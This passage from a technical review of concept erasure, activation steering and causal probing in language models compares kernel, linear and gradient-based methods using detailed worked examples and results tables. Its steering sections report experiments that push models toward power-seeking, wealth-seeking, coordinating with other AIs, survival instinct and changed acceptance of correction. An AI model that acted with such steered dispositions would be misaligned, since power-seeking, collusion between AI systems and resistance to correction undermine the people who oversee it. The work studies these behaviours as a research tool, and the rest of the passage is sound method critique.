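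The edit did little damage. Similarities between word vectors correlated with human judgements at 0.400 before the erasure and at 0.387 to 0.396 afterwards. In a test on BERT representations of short biographies, erasing gender with a Gaussian kernel lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 76.9% to 74.2%.

### Why the protection did not transfer

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the failure to the change of kernel. A different kernel, or the same one with different settings, has a different feature map, so removing what separates the classes in one feature space need not affect another. For example, they say that even the features of a linear kernel are not a subset of those of a degree-2 polynomial kernel.

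That illustration is wrong for the kernels they used. Expanding the degree-2 kernel gives

(γx·y + α)² = γ²(x·y)² + 2γα(x·y) + α².

If α is positive, the middle term is the linear kernel multiplied by a constant, so the polynomial features include the original coordinates. The paper notes an exception in a footnote, for cases where one coordinate has the same value in all examples. A positive α has the same effect as such a coordinate, and α was always between 0.8 and 1.2 in the paper's polynomial erasures.

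The same expansion causes a bigger problem for the explanation. Any degree-3 polynomial kernel with positive γ and α can represent every polynomial of degree at most 3, and changing γ and α only changes how heavily it weights the terms. When the erasure used degree 3 and γ = 0.05, an adversary with the same settings scored 0.49, while the polynomial adversary, with degree 3, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, scored 0.98. The polynomial that the second adversary found is also a linear classifier in the feature space from which the erasure was supposed to remove gender, so gender was still linearly separable there. The first adversary most likely missed it because its kernel gives the cubic terms a thousandth of the weight that the second's does, so using them requires very large coefficients.

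The erasure worked in the approximate feature space, where a linear classifier scored 50.59%, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common class. After the mapping back to the original space, an adversary with the same kernel and settings reached as much as 93%. A change of kernel can't explain that recovery, so something must have gone wrong in the approximation, the mapping back, or both.

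For 300-dimensional vectors, the exact degree-3 kernel has about 4.6 million features, but the Nyström step reduces them to 1,024 combinations. The adversaries used the exact kernel, so they had access to combinations that the erasure did not cover.

The mapping back was accurate on average, with an error of 1.81% of the squared length of the erased features. But each of the 1,024 directions accounts for only about 0.1% of the squared length on average, so the mapping could still have been very inaccurate in the one direction that mattered.

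Recovery by the same kernel also increased with γ, which the averages in the table don't show. As γ rose from 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.2, recovery rose from 0.49 to 0.68 and 0.89 with Gaussian kernels, and from 0.62 to 0.77 and 0.88 with Laplace kernels. A small γ makes these kernels smoother, and on vectors of length 1 it makes the Gaussian kernel close to linear. The method thus protected gender best from the kernels least able to use nonlinear information.

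In the transfer tests, every nonlinear adversary had a larger γ than any erasure with the same type of kernel, so the tests can't separate the effect of changing the adversary from the effect of making it more strongly nonlinear. A fairer test would include adversaries with a smaller γ than the erasure.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) gives another explanation. Linear erasure in a kernel space protects only against linear classifiers in that space, so a classifier that finds nonlinear patterns among the same features can still recover the concept. Linear erasure would be enough only if the features were roughly Gaussian, since zero covariance implies independence for a Gaussian distribution.

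In Example B, the features of (1, 1) after the erasure are (1, 1, 0), and the first two still have the same sign. This would be true even if features could be mapped back perfectly. The matching signs explain the neural network's 97% well, but not recovery by the same kernel, which needed only a linear classifier in the feature space.

Removing only one dimension probably contributed too. That is enough to stop linear classifiers from recovering a property with two values, but 1,023 dimensions remain. In the earlier experiment, INLP removed 35 dimensions from GloVe vectors, and a small nonlinear network then reached 85% rather than 97%. This comparison is rough because it spans two experiments, and Ravfogel and colleagues didn't report kernel erasure with more dimensions.

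Davies and Khakzar are right that a linear method doesn't carry over directly, but the obstacle is narrower than their wording suggests. The algebra of the linear game carried over without difficulty, but the guarantee did not, because it covers linear classifiers on the erased features, while the rest of a network receives activations and processes them nonlinearly.

### Nonlinear erasure since 2025

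More recent erasure methods are optimised to make the edited vectors statistically independent of the property, rather than just to make a linear classifier fail in one feature space. If this succeeds, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover the property from those vectors.

One way is to keep the edit linear but choose it by a nonlinear criterion. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns projections that make the whole distribution of activations match across the values of a property, whereas LEACE matches only the averages. In example B, projecting out either neuron would satisfy this criterion, but projecting out (1, 1) would not, because it sends both activations with matching signs to (0, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged. The form of an edit and the kind of information it removes are therefore separate choices, although the names of the levels tend not to distinguish them.

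The paper gives two reasons for staying with projections. Nonlinear erasure functions may damage unrelated information, and some earlier methods used invertible functions, which can't strictly erase anything because the input can be computed from the output. Even so, the paper describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

Akbari and colleagues use a nonlinear edit and measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The linear version of this measure sums the squared covariances between the coordinates of the activation and the label. HSIC does the same with kernel features. For some kernels, including the Gaussian, it is 0 only if the activation and the label are independent. In example B, the linear measure is 0, but adding h₁h₂ as a feature raises it to 1, because this product always equals Z.

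Obliviator trains an encoder to produce output that has low HSIC with the unwanted property and high HSIC with the original activation and, if labels are available, with the task. It then looks for functions of that output that make the wanted information easier to detect without making the unwanted property easier to detect. It repeats both steps, training a new encoder each time.

Kernelized Concept Erasure edits the features, and the result then has to be mapped back to activation space. Obliviator computes the features from the encoder's output, after the edit, so it doesn't need to find a pre-image. But its objective only rewards keeping information in some form, and doesn't require the output to resemble an activation. This suits training a new classifier on the erased vectors, but in causal probing the next layer of the original network has to be able to use them.

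Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a route back to activation space. Their encoder turns an activation x into a code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from the code together with the value of the property. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(code, property).

The decoder receives the property separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. The HSIC term penalises the encoder if it does.

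Simai and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for ideal erasure. The reconstruction must be perfect, and the code T must be independent of the property C. For discrete variables, we can see why from the chain

I(X; T) = H(T) = H(T | C) = H(X | C),

where X is the activation, H measures uncertainty and I measures shared information. The first step holds because the encoder computes T from X, and the second because T is independent of C. The third holds because, once we know C, the encoder and decoder let us compute X and T from each other. The code thus contains all the uncertainty about the activation that remains after we know the property, and no code that is independent of the property can contain more.

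The theorem describes a perfect result but, as Simai and colleagues say, doesn't show that training reaches one. They also assume that the property is independent of everything else worth keeping. Real text often violates this assumption, as in the sentences where the subject and the second noun usually agreed in number. In a simulation, small departures from independence did correspondingly small harm.

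To change the property, an experimenter keeps the code and gives the decoder a different value. This is a counterfactual intervention, and the decoder has learned to produce vectors that look like real activations. The method doesn't support concept removal inside the network in the same way, because the code is free of the property but isn't an activation, and the decoder can only produce an activation by putting some value of the property back in.

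Simai and colleagues say that the ideal conditions also make this kind of edit exact. Example B suggests that those conditions are not enough. One encoder could keep h₁ as the code, with a decoder that returns (h₁, h₁Z). Another could keep h₂, with a decoder that returns (h₂Z, h₂). Both reconstruct all four activations perfectly, and both codes are independent of Z. But when we flip Z, the first turns (1, 1) into (1, −1) and the second turns it into (−1, 1). If h₁ and h₂ each encode something the experimenter cares about, the two edits have different side effects, and the training objective does not favor either one.

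### Steering with kernels

Steering means editing activations to push a model towards some behaviour, such as a cheerful tone. The usual linear method takes the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples, scales it by a chosen strength, and adds it to the model's activations. Two methods from 2026 replace this fixed vector with one that depends on the activation, and differ in how they return to activation space.

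Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use kernel principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation among kernel features. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3, they map the training activations to a small number of these components and take the direction ẑ from one class average to the other. While the model writes, they apply the following steps to the activation h of the latest token:

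1. Compute the components φ(h).
2. Map them straight back with an approximate inverse ψ, and record the residual h − ψ(φ(h)), which is whatever the round trip lost.
3. Move the components a distance α along ẑ and map the result back.
4. Add the residual.

Putting these together gives

h′ = h + ψ(φ(h) + αẑ) − ψ(φ(h)).

The edit is the difference between two approximate pre-images. When α = 0, the edit is zero, however bad the approximation, and errors that affect both pre-images equally cancel out. Kernelized Concept Erasure lacks this safeguard. But the residual doesn't solve the problem when the shifted point has no pre-image. In example B, steering (1, 1) towards a negative product would again aim at features like (1, 1, −1), which have no pre-image.

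Raval and colleagues compared their method with linear steering on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, they had the model choose between two answers and measured how much the probability of the answer showing the behaviour increased. For four style traits, they had another language model score free text.

| Measure | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
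|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Accepting correction | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

According to the abstract, the method "consistently outperforms" linear steering, but in the table it wins ten of the sixteen comparisons, loses five and ties one. On Llama, each method wins four. Some gains are large, but the largest, 93.4% against 2.1%, comes from a model on which linear steering barely affected any of the four behaviours. Linear steering worked well for style on the same model, so I would want that baseline tuned more carefully before crediting the kernel with the whole difference.

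Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, avoid the pre-image problem altogether. They never move in the feature space. They define a score for any activation x,

Π(x) = average of κ(x, b) over target examples b − average of κ(x, a) over source examples a,

and follow its gradient in the original coordinates, much as gradient-based interventions follow the gradient of a probe. Every point along the way is an ordinary vector of neuron values. With a Gaussian kernel, each target example pulls the activation towards itself and each source example pushes it away, and nearby examples count for more.

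With a linear kernel, the gradient is the same everywhere and equals the difference between the two averages, so the usual steering method is a special case. Abdullaev and colleagues point out that this case has no signal when the averages are equal, whereas with a Gaussian kernel the score is zero everywhere only if the two distributions are identical.

Example B fits this description, and it also shows that having a signal isn't enough. Suppose the source is the activations with matching signs, the target is the other two, and the kernel is Gaussian with width 1. At (1, 1) the difference in averages is zero, but the gradient of the score is about (−0.12, −0.12). It points towards neither target because (1, −1) and (−1, 1) contribute equally to it. Small steps along the gradient keep the two neurons equal and end at (0, 0). Starting from (1, 0.9), they would reach a point with opposite signs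 by changing the sign of h₂, whereas from (0.9, 1) they would change the sign of h₁. A small accidental difference in the starting point therefore determines which property the edit damages.

In their experiments, Abdullaev and colleagues usually take a single step of fixed length. One test used Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, with a system prompt that discouraged each of six behaviours. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 test questions per behaviour. The last column gives the results with a 64-point Nyström approximation instead of the exact kernel.

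| Behaviour | No steering | Linear | Curveball | Exact kernel | Approximate kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Accepting correction | 0.1% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% | 51.8% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| Preferring immediate reward | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Survival instinct | 43.7% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
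| Sycophancy | 53.2% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 53.2% |

The exact kernel beat linear steering by 9 to 11 points on three behaviours and by less than one point on a fourth. No method had a noticeable effect on the last two. For accepting correction, the crude approximation did 8 points better than the exact kernel, a gap nearly as large as the exact kernel's lead over linear steering. If the gains came from following the geometry of the activations more faithfully, we would expect the approximation to do worse than the exact kernel. It did worse by only 1 point on hallucination and 3 points on immediate reward.

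Neither steering method includes a check, such as validation probes, for what else the edit changed inside the model. Some of the gains could therefore come from changing a property that is only correlated with the behaviour in the training examples.

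## How results from different levels can be compared

The steering experiments ranked linear and kernel methods by how much each changed the model's output. This is a poor way to compare causal probing results, because a larger effect may only mean a stronger or more damaging edit.

### Why raw effects mislead

Every method has a setting that controls how strongly it edits, but the units differ between methods. The setting is the number of dimensions removed (the rank) for INLP and RLACE, the constant α for AlterRep, the limit ε on how far the activation may move for gradient-based interventions, and the number of neurons for a neuron-level edit. It is not known how many neurons an experimenter would have to shift to match the removal of eight dimensions.

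The distance the activation moves is not a fair common unit either. In the two-neuron layer where matching signs mean a singular subject, lowering h₂ by slightly more than 1 turns (3, 1) into a plural activation, while raising h₁ by 100 leaves it singular.

Comparing methods at the settings where each changes the output most favors edits that damage other properties. Canby and colleagues tried this kind of comparison in the final layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. As they strengthened the gradient-based edits, the effect on the model's choice of verb kept growing after the edits had passed their best balance between changing the subject's grammatical number and sparing other properties. Tuning for the largest effect would have selected an edit that did more harm to those other properties.

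The methods also use different tests of success. INLP stops when a linear classifier can no longer predict the property, while a gradient-based intervention stops when its own nonlinear probe outputs the desired value. Either method can pass its own test and fail the other's. In constructed example B, LEACE passes the linear test without changing any activations.

### Validation probes as a common measure

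Canby and colleagues judge every method with the same validation probes. They use Wikipedia sentences that test subject-verb agreement. A selective edit should change how the model represents the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), but preserve how it represents the number of a second noun directly before the verb. Only about 17% of the sentences have such a noun, so selectivity can be measured only on those.

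Canby and colleagues trained the interventions' probes on 40% of the sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, and tested on the rest. In the test sentences with a second noun, that noun is plural after about 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones, so a probe for the subject's number could use the second noun's number as a cue. The researchers removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data so that those probes would tell the two properties apart. They left it in the data for the interventions because experimenters working with real text usually can't remove every such correlation.

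The measures compare the probabilities that a validation probe gives before and after an edit. The distance between two sets of probabilities P and Q is their total variation distance,

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|,

which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. For a counterfactual intervention, completeness on one sentence is

c = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal),

where P_goal gives the new value a probability of 1. With only two values, c is just the probability that the probe gives to the new value. For concept removal, the goal is an equal probability for each of the property's k values, and

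c = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(P_after, P_goal).

The factor k/(k − 1) stretches the scale so that the worst possible result again scores 0. Selectivity uses the validation probe for the property that should stay the same:

s = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m.

Here m is the largest distance that P_before allows, which is 1 minus its smallest probability. The averages of c and s over the test sentences are the method's completeness C and selectivity S, and their harmonic mean is its reliability:

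R = 2CS/(C + S).

Suppose an edit to the sentence about the boy raises the probability of a plural subject from 2% to 80%, but lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 90% to 60%. The edit's completeness is 0.80, its selectivity is 1 − 0.30/0.90 = 0.67, and its reliability is 0.73. An edit that does nothing has a reliability near 0, whereas an ordinary average of completeness and selectivity would be about 0.5.

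Canby and colleagues dealt with the different units by running each method at a range of strengths and reporting the strength that gave the highest reliability. The settings they tried included 29 values of ε and ranks up to 40.

### Results for BERT

The table gives the results for BERT's final layer. The last three methods are gradient-based interventions that attack the probe. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

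| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 | rank 8 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 | rank 33 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | α = 0.1 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 | ε = 0.112 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 | ε = 0.112 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 | ε = 0.112 |

AlterRep, a linear method, was clearly the most reliable. It also led in layers 10 and 11, but the gradient-based methods led in layers 1 to 9.

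INLP and FGSM have reliability scores only 0.09 apart, but their edits fail in different ways. INLP spared the second noun fairly well but left most of the subject's encoding in place, so we would learn little if BERT's choice of verb stayed the same after this edit. FGSM changed the subject's encoding almost completely but also disturbed the second noun, so a change in BERT's choice of verb would be ambiguous. An experimenter comparing methods needs both components of the score as well as their mean.

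In these experiments, the ε of 0.112 limits the change to each neuron separately. FGSM changes every neuron by the full 0.112, so across BERT's 768 neurons it moves the activation a Euclidean distance of 0.112 × √768, or about 3.1.

INLP and RLACE are also at a disadvantage because they remove a property instead of replacing it. Suppose an edit lowers the probe's probability that the subject is singular from nearly 100% to 50%. The edit is complete if the aim was removal, but half complete if the aim was a switch to plural. A removal scores well only if it leaves this probability at about 50%, whereas a counterfactual edit can push it well below 50% without losing completeness.

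The validation probe may not output 50% when the information about number is gone. About 70% of subjects are singular, and Canby and colleagues kept this imbalance when they trained the validation probes. If an activation contains nothing about number, a probe could reasonably predict singular with 70% probability, which gives a removal completeness of only 0.60. Canby and colleagues argue that the target should be 50% because the probe is meant to read out what the model encodes, not predict the true label. This target is sensible, but nothing in the probe's training pushes its output towards 50% in such cases. Even so, the imbalance can't explain a completeness of 0.33.

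None of the six methods removes a property nonlinearly, so comparing INLP with FGSM changes both the level of representation and the aim, from removing the property to replacing it. The fairest test of linear against nonlinear methods is to compare AlterRep with the gradient-based methods, since all of them try to replace the property.

### Results for other models

The first version of the study, from 2024, covered only BERT. A later version added GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, which produce text one word at a time, and it reversed the ranking. The table gives each method's best reliability in the final layer. To save computation, Canby and colleagues ran only three methods on the two largest models.

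| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |

The gradient-based methods performed best in every layer of the four added models. In the abstract published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones, except in BERT's last three layers.

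The linear methods probably failed because they used poor directions, so this result is not evidence that these models mostly encode number nonlinearly. A linear method should have its best chance in GPT-2's final layer, because the model chooses the verb there by a linear rule. Yet INLP scored 0.11 and AlterRep 0.43 in that layer, while PGD scored 0.98. INLP and AlterRep both take their directions from classifiers trained to predict the property, and Emneby and colleagues found that the direction that predicts best can be a bad one to edit.

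Canby and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers may encode information more nonlinearly than final ones. In Pythia-160M, all the linear methods were more reliable in the first and last layers than in between. They acknowledge that GPT-2 doesn't fit this pattern, and say their results neither confirm nor refute the linear representation hypothesis. I think that is right, because the scores rank particular methods, and we can judge a level only by the best method tried at it so far. The comparison didn't include LEACE, ridge regression or alignment search.

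### Can a probe judge fairly between levels?

A validation probe is a classifier, so using one also means assuming a level of representation. In example B, a linear validation probe would give both values a probability of 50% before and after any edit. Every removal would therefore look complete, including one that did nothing. This case is easy to catch because the probe does no better than chance even before the edit. Canby and colleagues check for this, and their validation probes were 97.3% accurate for the subject and 94.4% for the second noun.

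Even a highly accurate validation probe can miss remaining information when a network stores the property twice. Suppose we add a third neuron to example B, with h₃ = 1 when Z is 1 and h₃ = −1 when Z is 0, so that both h₃ and the product h₁h₂ determine Z. A linear validation probe will rely on h₃ and be perfectly accurate. If we zero h₃, this probe can no longer predict Z, so the removal looks complete even though h₁h₂ still determines Z. The same could happen with a nonlinear validation probe, which may never have learned to use the product because h₃ was enough to classify every training example.

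Canby and colleagues chose the most accurate validation probe from linear and nonlinear candidates, and it was nonlinear every time. This could favour the gradient-based methods, whose own probes are nonlinear networks of the same kind. An attack designed to cause errors in one classifier often works on another trained for the same task, so a gradient-based edit might change the validation probe's prediction without changing the information the language model uses.

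When the experiments were repeated with linear validation probes to check for this bias, the methods ranked in much the same order. However, INLP and RLACE appeared more complete but less selective, because a linear probe reacts more strongly to a linear edit, whichever property the probe reads. AlterRep also lost selectivity, and its lead in BERT's last layers shrank, so linear validation probes do not always favor linear methods.

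This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on nonlinear validation probes. It is weaker evidence against the worry that the edits fool classifiers, because linear and nonlinear probes trained on the same activations can share weaknesses. The model's own behaviour is better evidence against that worry. When Canby and colleagues passed the edited final-layer activations to the rest of the model, the more complete edits changed its choice of verb more, and the counterfactual methods could reverse nearly all of its correct choices. So the edits changed something the model uses, though at high strengths some of the effect may come from damage to the activations.

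Another objection is that edits can produce activations unlike any in the validation probe's training data. This applies most to removal, since the resulting activations match no real sentence. One could retrain the probe on the edited activations, as most tests of concept erasure do. Canby and colleagues reject this because causal probing is meant to show what an existing model uses. The model isn't retrained on the edited activations, so they argue that the probe shouldn't be either. For the same reason, they object to earlier criticism of linear removal, which mostly showed that a model could relearn a removed property with further training.

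Their argument holds for retraining, but a frozen probe and a frozen model may still respond differently to an unfamiliar activation. After amnesic probing removed part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, later layers made it linearly available again without any retraining. A validation probe at the edited layer would not have detected the information, even though later layers recovered it. Probing a later layer as well would catch some of these cases.

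Selectivity covers only labelled properties, and here the only one it covered was the number of the second noun. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 therefore doesn't measure its effect on tense, word meaning or anything else in the activation. The formulas allow any number of additional properties, but Canby and colleagues say they deliberately chose a simple task to test the framework first.

### Which comparisons the framework permits

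Davies co-wrote both this framework and the claim that findings from different levels cannot be directly compared. The two positions are compatible if we separate the quality of an edit from the conclusion an experimenter draws from it. A validation probe needs only the activation before and after the edit, so it can score a projection and a gradient-based edit in the same way, which is enough to refute the claim in its general form.

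The comparison is valid only for one layer of one model, with the same sentences and validation probes, so INLP's effect in one paper can't be compared with PGD's in another. A ranking of neurons and a direction also remain different kinds of findings.

Canby and colleagues also compared only two of the three levels, since none of their methods edits individual neurons. It would be straightforward to add one that does. The experimenter could shift the top n neurons in the PROBELESS ranking, as Antverg and Belinkov did, treat n as the strength, and report the n with the highest reliability. This would show how much reliability is lost by editing only neurons, and the loss could differ between MLP activations and the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

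### A second study with a different ranking

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same three measures to a method that needs no probe for the intervention. Their method, HDMI, uses the language model's own scores for the next word. To make the subject plural, it follows the gradient of

(score for "open") − (score for "opens")

with respect to the activation. At the final layer, where they intervene, each word's score is a linear function of the activation. The gradient is therefore w_open − w_opens, where each w is the word's row in the model's last matrix, and it is the same at every step and for every sentence with this verb. With the settings they report, 30 steps of size 1, HDMI adds 30(w_open − w_opens) to the activation. So although HDMI is a gradient-based method, at the final layer it is a linear edit.

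The table gives the results on sentences from the same Wikipedia collection that Canby and colleagues used.

| Method | Llama-3-8B completeness | Llama-3-8B selectivity | Llama-3-8B reliability | Pythia-70M reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

On Llama, AlterRep was far more reliable than FGSM and PGD, the opposite of what Canby and colleagues found on every model except BERT. On Pythia-70M the nonlinear methods beat AlterRep, as they had on the larger Pythias. (A second table in the paper gives PGD a reliability of 0.47 on Pythia-70M, but its entries are identical to those for Llama, which suggests a copying error.)

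The choice of direction mattered at least as much as the level. HDMI and AlterRep both make linear edits at this layer, but HDMI was more reliable by 0.10 on Llama and by 0.40 on Pythia-70M, where HDMI ranked first and AlterRep last.

I wouldn't put much weight on the low scores for FGSM and PGD. In the experiments by Canby and colleagues, the gradient-based methods always scored within 0.05 of each other on the same model. Khorasani and colleagues report 0.91 for FGSM and 0.36 for PGD on one set of agreement sentences with Llama. PGD is essentially FGSM with more steps, so a gap this large suggests poor settings. Khorasani and colleagues tried only three ε values (0.5, 1 and 10), whereas Canby and colleagues tried 29, starting at 0.005. Khorasani and colleagues also report that the probe behind the three older methods was only about 70% accurate at first on some Pythia-70M tasks, which made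 the edits unstable until they gave it more training data. Even with a common measure, a comparison is unfair if the search over edit strengths is much better for one method than for another.

The two studies also measure selectivity slightly differently. Canby and colleagues used a second noun that was either singular or plural, while Khorasani and colleagues added a third label for sentences without a second noun. The validation probe therefore has a different task in each study, which is another reason not to compare a 0.77 from one paper with a 0.83 from the other.

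The problem is worse on CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests that Khorasani and colleagues also used. The property to preserve in these tests is the type of the last preposition before the predicted word. But in one test the model completes "John walked because" with "he" or "she", and there is no preposition to preserve. All four methods scored a perfect selectivity of 1 on this test with both models, most likely because the validation probe had only one possible label to predict. With selectivity fixed at 1, reliability on this test depends only on completeness.

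An edit can also score 0.5 on completeness while ignoring its target value. CausalGym has equal numbers of examples in each direction, such as "he" to "she" and "she" to "he", so an edit that sends every activation to "she" succeeds half the time. Combined with an automatic selectivity of 1, this gives a reliability of 0.67. AlterRep has exactly this score on three tests with Pythia-70M, which could be mistaken for moderate success.

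Khorasani and colleagues say in their abstract that HDMI "consistently achieves higher reliability" than earlier methods. HDMI was more reliable on the Wikipedia sentences and on most of CausalGym, but there were clear exceptions, such as a CausalGym test with Llama where it scored 0.63 and FGSM scored 0.96.

HDMI has a deeper weakness as a causal probing method. It computes an edit that makes "open" more likely than "opens", so a change in the verb shows only that the edit did what it was optimised to do. The same edit would change the verb in a model that matched verbs to the nearest noun, or one that produced them at random. Khorasani and colleagues sensibly judge HDMI by validation probes alone and not by the model's output. Its high completeness shows that, in the final layer, moving towards a plural verb also moves the encoding of the subject towards plural, but it doesn't show whether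 the model produced the verb because of the subject.

### Letting the network be the judge

Interchange interventions can be used to compare levels without validation probes. The experimenter specifies what the output should be after a swap, then checks whether the network's later layers produce it. This test doesn't assume a particular level of representation, because the later layers process the swapped activation in their usual way.

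Two benchmarks, MIB and *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), score neurons, sparse autoencoder latents and learned subspaces on the same tasks. Canby and colleagues describe *RAVEL* as broadly analogous to their own framework. The methods in these comparisons differ only in which part of the activation they copy from one run to another, so the same test applies to a neuron and a subspace.

The test has to cover the properties that should stay the same as well as the target. In the earlier two-neuron layer, the sum h₁ + h₂ encodes the subject and the difference h₁ − h₂ encodes the second noun. "The boy with the keys" has the activation (3, 1), and "the boys with the key" has (−3, −1). Copying h₁ from the second run into the first gives (−3, 1), with sum −2 and difference −4. Copying the sum instead gives (−1, −3), with sum −4 and difference 2. Both swaps make the sum negative, so the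 network switches to a plural verb either way, and the neuron and the subspace get the same perfect score in an experiment that measures only the verb. However, only the neuron swap changes the difference, which was 2 in the first run.

To distinguish swapping h₁ from swapping the sum, the experimenter needs a second prompt whose answer depends on whether there is one key or several. Only swapping h₁ changes that answer. This test serves the same purpose as a selectivity measure, but it uses the network's answer instead of a validation probe's.

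Behavioural tests need paired inputs, and each property they test has to affect some output. Validation probes can check a property that the network encodes but doesn't use on the available prompts. They can also score edits such as INLP and FGSM, which take no values from another run. Where both kinds of test are possible, a probe can miss an encoding that the network uses, while a behavioural test can miss damage to information that none of its prompts require.

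## Whether a more expressive intervention finds the model's own variable

In an interchange test, the network's later layers determine whether a swap has the predicted effect. But the experimenter usually trains the map that selects what to swap, and a flexible enough map might produce the effect by itself, even if the network never used the variable. Researchers debated much the same problem with probes before they turned to interventions.

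### The older dispute about probes

One side of the dispute relied on Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random labels. Their control tasks gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always have label 7. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. Nonlinear probes did this well, so their success on real properties was weaker evidence about the network.

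In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued for the opposite choice. They recommended the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a restricted probe may miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly. But if a layer gives every sentence a different activation, the activation identifies the sentence, and a powerful enough probe can recover any property of the sentence from it. The probe could do the same from the text itself, so we would learn nothing about the network from the probe's accuracy.

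Sutter and colleagues say that the probing literature never settled this. Researchers proposed compromises, such as reporting a probe's complexity alongside its accuracy. Interventions seemed to make the question less pressing, because they test whether the network uses a property. Sutter and colleagues argue that the same problem arises with the alignment map.

### Three kinds of alignment map

An alignment map φ turns an activation into new coordinates. In an interchange test, each variable of the hypothesised algorithm has its own coordinates. The experimenter copies their values from a second run, then uses the inverse map φ⁻¹ to turn the edited coordinates back into an activation. Neurons, linear subspaces and nonlinear features correspond to three choices of φ.

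| Level | Alignment map | What the search adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | φ(h) = h | which neurons belong to each variable |
| Linear | φ(h) = Wh, with W orthogonal | the matrix W |
| Nonlinear | φ(h) = output of a reversible network | the weights of the reversible network |

At the neuron level, Sutter and colleagues add neurons to each variable one at a time, choosing whichever helps most. At the linear level they use distributed alignment search, and at the nonlinear level they train the reversible network in the same way. For both of these levels, they fix the number of coordinates per variable in advance.

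A reversible network stays invertible however complicated its parts are. Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the layer, we compute b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). F and G themselves don't have to be invertible. Adding layers, or making F and G wider, makes the map more expressive, so an experimenter can increase its flexibility in steps and watch what happens to interchange intervention accuracy.

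### Why some map always works

Méloux and colleagues had already shown that several different algorithms can align with the same network. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we allow arbitrary invertible maps, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The network has countably many possible inputs. This is true of text, because there are only countably many finite strings.
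- Different inputs never produce the same activation, at any layer. For transformers with random initial weights, this holds with probability 1 if we ignore rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
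- The network gives the correct output on every unedited input.

For example, an algorithm could match a network that always chooses the right verb by checking whether the sentence has an even number of letters, checking again, and outputting the right verb if the two answers agree and the wrong verb if they don't. Without an intervention, the answers always agree, so the algorithm is always right. If we replace the first answer with one from a sentence where it is different, the algorithm outputs the wrong verb. According to the theorem, some alignment map makes the corresponding swaps in the network have exactly the same effect, although the network may never count letters.

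The proof starts by numbering all possible sentences. Each has its own activation, so φ can give sentence 17 the coordinates (17, 17) and sentence 42 the coordinates (42, 42). Either coordinate alone identifies the sentence, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. Copying the first coordinate from sentence 42 into the run on sentence 17 gives (42, 17).

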